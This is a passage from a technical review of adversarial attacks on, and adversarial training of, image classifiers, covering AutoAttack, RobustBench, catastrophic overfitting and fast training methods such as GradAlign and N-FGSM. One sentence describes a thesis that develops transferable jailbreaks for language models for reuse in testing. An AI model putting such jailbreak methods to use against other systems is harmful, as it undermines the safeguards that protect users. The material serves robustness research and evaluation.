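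Several items check the attack rather than the model. Iterative attacks should cause more errors than single-step ones. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the attack hasn't converged. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing as the perturbation budget grows, since a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey. FGSM can fail this check even on a model whose gradients aren't masked, because it searches along one line and may never pass near the grey image.

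One version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist item by item and gives one item as "Do not use Fast Gradient Sign Method". It leaves out the word "exclusively", which the original heading has in brackets. This stricter rule does little harm when the tester runs PGD with 100 steps, as that paper does. But if a tester counts an image as a failure whenever any attack succeeds, adding FGSM can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy.

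Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient. An ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry's adversarial training doesn't satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues put most weight on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the particular defence.

### AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes skill and time, and its settings are easy to get wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines had overestimated robustness. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose, as the minimum test for any new defence. They blamed PGD's failures on its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and changed both.

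#### The automatic step size

Their version of PGD, called APGD, chooses its own step size:

1. The first step is 2ε long, the full width of the perturbation ball.
2. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if it kept the step size at the last check and has found no higher loss since.
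4. After halving the step size, it continues from the best point found so far.

Long early steps explore the ball of allowed perturbations, and shorter later steps increase the loss further around the best point found. Each step also adds a quarter of the previous movement.

APGD's first step is effectively an FGSM step. It moves every pixel by 2ε in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips the result to the budget, which from any starting point in the ball lands on the corner those signs select. APGD returns the point with the highest loss it finds, so the other 99 steps cannot make the attack weaker than this first one.

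#### A loss that resists rescaling

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 changes none of its labels, but it can round the gradient of cross-entropy to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(true logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 12, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −(12 − 7)/(12 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The DLR is positive only when the model misclassifies the image. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because dividing by the gap between the top two would give −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack would have nothing to maximise.

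On 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, the new loss, DLR, lowered accuracy more than the automatic step size did. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest, and 54.00% under APGD. Using DLR with APGD reduced it to 48.53%.

#### The four attacks together

| Attack | How it searches | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
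| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the true label | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Tries nine wrong labels in turn | 900 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that gives each of nine wrong labels | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Changes square patches at random, without gradients | 5,000 forward passes |

The model counts as wrong on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Testing an image that resists all four takes at least 1,900 gradient computations and 5,000 further forward passes, compared with one gradient computation for FGSM.

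Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In nine tests of randomised defences, robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, by more than ten points in seven.

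Five of the models show why the set needs different kinds of attack. Figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and the names are those of the groups that trained the models:

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
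| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Ordinary PGD with the cross-entropy loss almost completely failed on Atzmon's model, where nearly every entry of the gradient had rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make it work. On Xiao's model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack did better than all three gradient-based attacks. Athalye and colleagues describe this second result as one of the signs of gradient masking.

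Square Attack also did best on Mądry's MNIST model, so gradient-based attacks miss some errors even on a model that is mostly robust. Of the attacks in this set, APGD with DLR was the most reliable. It was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, while APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one model.

The most robust MNIST model in the comparison provides a check on AutoAttack itself, because the model's designers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the attacks could have missed errors on at most 0.64% of images. Few other models come with such a proof, and a defence designed after 2020 may resist all four attacks for reasons unrelated to robustness.

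### RobustBench

A fixed test lets researchers compare models from different papers. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that compares them using AutoAttack. By 2022 it listed more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Beside each AutoAttack score, the leaderboard gives the best known figure for the model's robust accuracy, which can be updated if a stronger attack lowers it.

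Croce and Hein's own results show where the standings were in 2020. The models below had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack among those they tested with L∞ budgets, although on ImageNet they tested only one:

| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 59.2% | 28.4% |
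| ImageNet | 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% |

These figures are a historical baseline, since researchers have had six years to train better models. AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard test in September 2026, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the leaderboard contains only robust models, so it doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy they lose compared with normally trained models. It compared the two groups and found that the gap in accuracy on clean images is smaller for the newest robust models than for early ones, but still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

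### Comparing attacks under one computation limit

AutoAttack's designers chose its component attacks by testing them on defences. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, giving each attack the same limit on passes through the model.

The score, called optimality, covers all budgets at once. For each attack, Cinà and colleagues plotted accuracy against the budget and measured the area under the curve. A strong attack pushes accuracy down at small budgets, so its area is small. They then built a reference curve from the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found for each image, and computed

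optimality = (A − area for this attack) / (A − area for the reference)

A is the area there would be if no attack worked, measured up to the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. An attack with an area of 5 scores 4/6, or 67%, if A is 9 and the reference area is 3.

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit, the results included:

| Attack | Backward passes per image | Running time | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
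| FGSM | 20 | 7.9 s | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 128 | 64.1 s | 46.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 640 | 2,314.4 s | 62.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 989 | 692.3 s | 94.6% |
| APGD | 755 | 711.5 s | 97.5% |

The targeted version of APGD came first with 97.6%. It took 626.1 seconds, about 80 times as long as FGSM, which was among the five worst attacks in this category.

More computation didn't guarantee a better result, though. DeepFool took eight times as long as FGSM and scored lower, and Carlini and Wagner's attack took almost 300 times as long for about the same score. This is partly because the limit on passes cuts Carlini and Wagner's usual search short.

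The software implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. Under a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in another library, which restarted the attack five times at each budget and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet with an L∞ limit, APGD's original code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy loss, while a version that used DLR loss scored 97%.

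Most of the top attacks change their step size as they run, and no category winner used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also combines attacks, using sets of them that search for the smallest perturbation.

### Making strong tests cheaper

The obvious way to save compute is to stop an attack when further steps can't change the result. "Stop Walking in Circles!" by Doldo and colleagues describes one such case in PGD. With a fixed step size and a model that isn't random, each step depends only on the current image. If the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps for ever, so stopping it there doesn't affect the result.

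Other shortcuts introduce a small error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of AutoAttack and cuts each run from 100 steps to 40, on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. Models within the paper can still be compared with each other, since they all get the same shortened test, but the paper's figures aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Dropping FAB is also riskier for an unfamiliar defence. In 2020, FAB did better than any other single attack on several CIFAR-10 models, in one case by more than two points.

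A tester can also attack fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. If accuracy is near 50%, a random sample of that size gives a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

Even research on adversarial training methods designed to use fewer computing resources still tests models with computationally demanding attacks. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares such methods by testing each trained model with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and one further attack. It reports GPU time and memory for the training only.

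The evaluation half of Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, aims to save computation when testing language models and models that also accept images. It develops jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content it should refuse) that transfer better between models, so a tester can create an attack once and reuse it.

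### What FGSM can still tell a tester

FGSM is still useful as a quick first test. A defence that does as badly under it as an ordinary MNIST network needs no further testing, but high accuracy under FGSM does not show that a defence is robust.

Running an attack again with a larger budget can show that something is wrong with a model's gradients, as it did for Na's 110-layer network, which was more accurate at the larger budget. Other warning signs are higher accuracy under attack than on clean images and a gradient whose entries are nearly all zero, which a tester can check before altering any pixels. None of these checks would have caught every masked model, but they all take very little computation.

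FGSM can also help distinguish between models that nearly all fail under strong attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares a wide range of image classifiers, most of them undefended. AutoAttack pushed nearly all the undefended ones below 10% accuracy, so *Beyond Accuracy* uses FGSM and PGD to measure differences between them. Those scores measure robustness to moderate attacks, which may not match robustness in the worst case. In two of the paper's training setups, robustness improved by this measure but not under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

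## 2019–2020: cheap adversarial training returns, and collapses

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples on every pass through the data, so the amount of computation the attack takes matters more than it does in testing. Per image, FGSM training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, and seven-step PGD training takes eight times as much.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that seven-step PGD training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics processor. Two other groups had used 53 and 128 processors for adversarial training on ImageNet. FGSM training took much less computation but produced networks with little or no robustness to PGD. In 2019 and 2020, researchers found ways to get some of PGD training's robustness from single gradient steps, then found that these methods could fail suddenly.

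### "Free" adversarial training

FGSM training runs two backward passes because it needs the gradient for the image before it can make the adversarial example, and the gradient for the parameters afterwards. But a single backward pass can produce both gradients. Shafahi and colleagues used this in "free" adversarial training:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
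2. Update the parameters with their gradient.
3. Update the perturbation with the image gradient g, replacing δ with clip(δ + ε · sign(g)).
4. Repeat until the batch has been used m times, then move to the next batch and start from the same δ.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" repeats each batch m times in a row and divides the number of passes through the data by m, so the total number of updates stays the same. With m = 8, each batch gets eight perturbation updates in a row, much like an iterative attack. The network changes between those updates, so each one uses a gradient from slightly out-of-date parameters.

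On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, 10 restarts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 min |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 min |

Free training with each batch repeated m = 8 times matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100 it did better than PGD training on both clean and attacked images. But even without any attack, networks trained with large m were less accurate on clean images.

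On ImageNet, free training with m = 4 and a budget of 2/255 took less than 50 hours on four processors and reached 43.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary network. With a budget of 4/255, free training reached 31.8% under PGD, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long.

Reusing perturbations reduces the computation needed for training but is less suitable for testing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains against one set of adversarial variables, which it keeps from batch to batch and updates three times per batch. For evaluation, it starts a new set for every batch and takes more steps, because the old set might have become stuck at a poor local optimum during training.

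### Fast training with a random start

Free training takes full-sized FGSM steps, yet its networks resist PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, looked for the reason in the starting perturbation. Free training begins each batch with a perturbation made for different images, which is unlikely to be a good guess. They suspected that any start other than zero would work, and tried a simpler method:

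1. Draw a starting perturbation δ with every entry uniformly random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g at x + δ, and replace δ with clip(δ + α · sign(g)), where α is the step size.
3. Update the parameters on x + δ.

This takes two units per image, the same as FGSM training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a smaller network than Shafahi's. The attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts, and each training run took about 12 minutes:

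| Starting perturbation | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Uniformly random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Uniformly random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Uniformly random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The step size matters because clipping stops pixels at the edge of the perturbation ball. About half of them reach the edge with a step of ε, and about 62% do with the recommended step of 1.25ε. With a step of 2ε, every pixel reaches it wherever it started, so the attack produces only corners of the ball and the random start no longer protects the network.

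#### How much of the speed came from FGSM

Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from a competition for fast non-adversarial training. A cyclic learning rate raises the size of the parameter updates steadily from zero to a maximum and then lowers it, so training needs far fewer passes through the data. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

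They applied both techniques to all three methods and measured how long each took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the number of passes by the units per pass gives the total computation for each training image:

| Training | Passes through the data | Units per image, in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 80 | 17.5 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 80 | 17.4 min |
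| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 30 | 6.3 min |

Switching from PGD to FGSM made training 2.8 times faster. The older PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, 284 times as long as the new PGD run, although it trained a different network. Most of the reduction from days to minutes therefore came from changes other than the choice of attack.

*Fast is better than free* claims that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry's group had reported for an older PGD-trained network, which was tested with a weaker attack. But when Wong's team trained their own network with PGD for 40 passes, it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, 4.6 points above their best FGSM result.

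On ImageNet, they compared FGSM training with free training on one machine with four graphics processors:

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 hours |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 hours |
| FGSM with a random start | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 hours |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 hours |

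Networks trained with FGSM were about as robust as those trained with the free method, but 3.5 to 5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The training times differed partly because the FGSM runs used mixed precision and started with smaller versions of the images. Mixed precision alone would have cut free training to 38.8 hours.

### Why an earlier random start had failed

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had also put a random step before the gradient step in their method, R+FGSM, but Wong and colleagues note that training with it didn't produce networks that resist full-strength PGD. R+FGSM first moves each pixel up or down by exactly ε/2, while Wong's method moves each one by a random amount between −ε and ε. R+FGSM's gradient step is also shorter, at ε/2.

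Wong's team tried all four combinations on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, training ten networks for each. The table gives the average accuracy under PGD and the standard deviation across the ten:

| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

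The uniform start made the biggest difference, and the longer step helped only with it. With R+FGSM, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some networks must have become fairly robust while others failed almost completely.

Wong and colleagues attributed the difference to the variety of the training examples. R+FGSM changes every pixel by ε, −ε or nothing, and a network can learn to classify images correctly at those values without becoming robust to changes in between. As evidence, they ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network that had lost its robustness. They found more pixel changes with sizes between zero and ε than on a robust network, where most were close to ε.

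They also checked that the new method's robustness wasn't an artefact of a weak attack. Using exact verification on small MNIST networks, they found that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within a budget of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. They had trained for a budget of 0.3, but exact verification at that budget took too long.

But MNIST is unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding its pixels to black or white made an ordinary network about as robust as Mądry's PGD-trained one. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that Wong's method, with its uniform start, failed even on MNIST when training continued for 50 passes through the data.

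### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During single-step adversarial training, a network's robustness to iterative attacks suddenly falls to near zero, while its robustness to FGSM stays high. This explains how Mądry's FGSM-trained networks could have 0% accuracy under PGD, even though such networks can be fairly robust earlier in training.

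*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed one CIFAR-10 network through 30 passes of plain FGSM training with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around pass 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, PGD's average loss had never been more than 5% above FGSM's, so a single step had been a good approximation of a strong attack.

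Vivek and Babu saw a similar change in a wider CIFAR-10 network. Its logits for FGSM examples and iterative examples were close at first but diverged after about 8,000 parameter updates.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on its training images, whereas ordinary overfitting leaves it more accurate on those images than on new ones. The collapse doesn't lower clean accuracy, so tracking clean accuracy won't reveal it, as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA*. They add that most single-step methods can't recover once the collapse has happened.

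An occasional iterative attack is enough to detect the collapse. After each pass through the training data, Wong's team ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy had suddenly dropped. With plain FGSM training, stopping early produced a network with 38.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% after the full run. But its accuracy on clean images was only 71.1%, down from 85.2% after the full run, because it had less time to learn to classify ordinary images.

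### What the random start changes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that with the random start, catastrophic overfitting begins at a larger perturbation budget but still occurs. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and Wong's method worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, Wong's networks had zero accuracy under PGD.

They also tested whether networks need training examples from inside the perturbation ball. They trained with ten-step PGD but moved every finished perturbation to a corner, so that each pixel changed by exactly ε or −ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, versus 50.5% for normal PGD training. Interior examples are therefore unnecessary if the attack produces good corners. The experiment doesn't show whether variety helps when the attack has only one step.

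#### Smaller perturbations

They proposed instead that the random start works by making the average perturbation smaller. Suppose a pixel starts at a random value u between −ε and ε, and the gradient favours raising it. After the step and clipping, its change is either u + α or ε, whichever is smaller. Squaring this, averaging over u and taking the square root gives a typical change per pixel of

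√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The result is the same when the gradient step lowers the pixel. With a step of 1.25ε, the typical change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. With a step of 2ε, the typical change is the full ε, as in plain FGSM. Wong's training collapsed with this 2ε step.

Smaller perturbations help because FGSM's linear estimate of the loss becomes less accurate with distance. If this is the main effect, a shorter step without any randomness should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, stopping each run before any collapse:

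| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, step of 8/255 | 36.4% |
| Plain FGSM, step of 7/255 | 45.4% |
| FGSM with a random start, step of 10/255 | 45.6% |

Shortening the step by one brightness level gained nine points, and also adding randomness barely improved on that. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise reports that plain FGSM training with a step of 4/255 doesn't collapse. But training on smaller perturbations doesn't cover the outer part of the ball, so the network is less robust at larger budgets.

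This is strong evidence for CIFAR-10, but perturbation size can't explain Wong's MNIST results. If the random start is independent of the gradient and no pixel reaches the end of the brightness scale, the typical change per pixel is 0.71ε for R+FGSM and 0.82ε for the uniform start with a full step. The larger perturbations gave far better robustness on MNIST, so how the changes are distributed seems to matter there as well.

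#### Measuring local linearity

FGSM finds the point with the highest loss in the ball around an image if the gradient is the same throughout the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how much the gradient's direction changes between the image and a random point in the ball. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

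In the CIFAR-10 run that collapsed around pass 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. FGSM's perturbations also stopped pointing in the same direction as PGD's. Tramèr's group had called this change a degenerate minimum.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. Filters are small patterns of weights that the network applies across the image. One filter turned into a type of edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Adding random noise to an image then switched on many ReLU units that had been off for the original, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

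The same analysis explains why FGSM training works at first. Gradient alignment is provably at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer network with random weights, and it measured 0.85 in an untrained 18-layer network. So the loss is close enough to linear for FGSM to work when training begins, and the network becomes less linear only as it learns.

### GradAlign

If catastrophic overfitting comes from a loss of local linearity, training can discourage it directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

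L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ[1 − cos(∇L(θ, x, y), ∇L(θ, x + η, y))]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is a random point in the perturbation ball, and both gradients are with respect to the image. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so making them smaller doesn't reduce it.

Reducing the penalty requires computing how a gradient changes with the parameters, which means backpropagating through a backward pass. As a result, training took about three times as long as FGSM training, or roughly six units per image, compared with three for two-step PGD training.

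They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times with each method and tested it at its training budget, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
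| Free, m = 8 | 77.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At 16/255, GradAlign was the only method in the table with fewer than ten attack steps that reliably avoided collapse. Two-step PGD averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, because only some of its networks collapsed. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.8%.

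At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, however, two-step PGD gave slightly better clean and robust accuracy than GradAlign with about half the computation. GradAlign's penalty is useful mainly at budgets where faster methods collapse. It prevented catastrophic overfitting even at 32/255, but the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly.

AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than PGD. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.5% with GradAlign and 42.8% with a random start. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy was 28.9% under PGD but 20.6% under AutoAttack, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for about one test image in twelve.

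### When one step is enough for training

Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong attacks for testing but not for training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results support a narrower claim, that single-step examples are good enough for training while the loss stays close to linear throughout the perturbation ball. On CIFAR-10, all the methods they compared, including plain FGSM, performed almost equally well for perturbations up to 6/255. This fits the exception that Mądry's group had made for small perturbations.

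Adversarial training with a random start can work on CIFAR-10 but fail completely on other images at the same perturbation size. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the methods performed similarly only up to 4/255. At 8/255, training with a random start gave 0% accuracy against PGD attacks, compared with 42.1% for GradAlign and 52.1% for ten-step PGD training.

On ImageNet, the random start turned out to be unnecessary at the budgets that Wong's team had tested. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same training schedule with plain FGSM and found no collapse:

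| Budget | Plain FGSM, accuracy under PGD | FGSM with a random start, accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

On ImageNet at 6/255, only the version with the random start collapsed, after about three passes through the data. This is the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-10, and smaller perturbations can't explain it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

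## 2021–2026: explaining and preventing the collapse

By 2020, GradAlign could prevent catastrophic overfitting at large perturbation budgets, but it tripled FGSM training time. Later methods aimed for the same protection with less added training time. By 2026, the best of them were within half a percentage point of multi-step training on CIFAR-10, although researchers still disagreed about why catastrophic overfitting happens.

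### Stronger noise without clipping

Wong's method starts from random noise, takes a gradient step and clips the result to the perturbation ball. The clipping removes part of the gradient step, and it removes more when the noise is larger. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, dropped the clipping and treated the noise as a change to the training image, separate from the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

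1. Draw noise η with every entry uniformly random between −2ε and 2ε, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient g at x + η.
3. Update the parameters on x + η + ε · sign(g).

A pixel can therefore end up 3ε from its original value. The method takes two units of computation per image, the same as plain FGSM training. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Budget | Plain FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign | N-FGSM |
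|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 19.0% |

N-FGSM was about as robust as GradAlign in a third of the time, with slightly lower clean accuracy at 8/255 (80.4% versus 81.7%).

This result is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's idea that a random start helps by making perturbations smaller. If the noise is independent of the gradient, N-FGSM's typical change per pixel is √(4/3 + 1) ε, or 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for Wong's method. Larger perturbations don't prevent collapse by themselves, though. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the gradient step without adding noise, the networks still collapsed. A longer step also seems to need more noise. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% accuracy under PGD, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

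The usual noise level of 2ε wasn't always enough. SVHN at ε = 12/255 needed 3ε, and a wider network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 needed 4ε.

Their ImageNet runs also cast doubt on an earlier result from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who had seen Wong's method collapse at 6/255 when plain FGSM training did not. In the new runs at that budget, plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08% accuracy under PGD, while Wong's method kept 16.5% and N-FGSM kept 17.1%. Which method failed probably depended on chance or small differences in training.

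### Choosing the step size

Another approach is to shorten the step when the full one would overshoot. Kim, Lee and Lee's method tests several points between the original image and the end of Wong's perturbation, then uses the results to choose how far to move. Because of the extra forward passes, it takes about 1.5 times as much computation as FGSM training.

In tests by de Jorge and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this search gave 33.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.1% for N-FGSM. Its clean accuracy was much higher, at 89.0% versus 80.6%. At large budgets, the search didn't prevent the collapse even with twice as many test points. Multiplying Wong's perturbation by random fractions between 0 and 1, instead of searching for the right size, avoided the collapse at every budget and gave better robustness.

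Other methods set the step from the size of the gradient, or from how similar the starting noise is to the gradient's direction.

### Penalising abnormal adversarial examples

A gradient step can overshoot so far that it lowers the loss, as FGSM's did in the two-pixel example. Researchers call the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples. These inputs become more common when a network collapses. In 2023 Lin, Yu and Liu proposed AAER, which adds a penalty for abnormal adversarial examples to the training loss.

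*FastAT Benchmark*, which retrains more than twenty methods under identical conditions, includes a version of AAER that uses N-FGSM's noise. This version took about as long to train as N-FGSM but was no more robust. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 47.4% with AAER's penalty and 47.8% without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 22.7% with the penalty and 24.9% without. The penalty may still help where N-FGSM performs poorly. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, Teymourian and colleagues measured 17.2% for AAER and 15.5% for N-FGSM.

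### SORA: estimating where the loss peaks

Teymourian and colleagues used FGSM at a range of budgets to test a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the smaller budget of 2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network has learned to classify images correctly only at certain perturbation sizes.

Their method, SORA, estimates how far a step can go before the loss starts to fall. Let p be the sign of the gradient g at the starting point, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The loss initially rises along p at a rate of Σ|gᵢ|, and after the step it rises at a rate of p·g′. If the loss is quadratic along that line, the rate changes steadily, and the loss peaks at a step of

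α / (1 − p·g′ / Σ|gᵢ|)

In the earlier example, a step of size ε raises the loss by 10ε − 40ε². A step of 0.05 reduces the slope from 10 to 6, so the formula gives 0.05 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.125, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

As in free adversarial training, the backward pass for the parameter update also gives the second gradient. This gradient comes too late for the current batch, so SORA uses a running average of the slope ratio over past batches to set one maximum step for the next batch. It replaces the α in the numerator with the constant 0.02 and caps the maximum at 2ε. SORA starts from noise of up to ε, then moves each pixel value by a random step between zero and that maximum, without clipping the result to the perturbation ball.

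On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout training. This happens whenever the slope keeps more than about 68% of its starting value, so the second-order estimate had little to do there. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. The table gives results at 8/255 for one network design:

| Training | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: AutoAttack |
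|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
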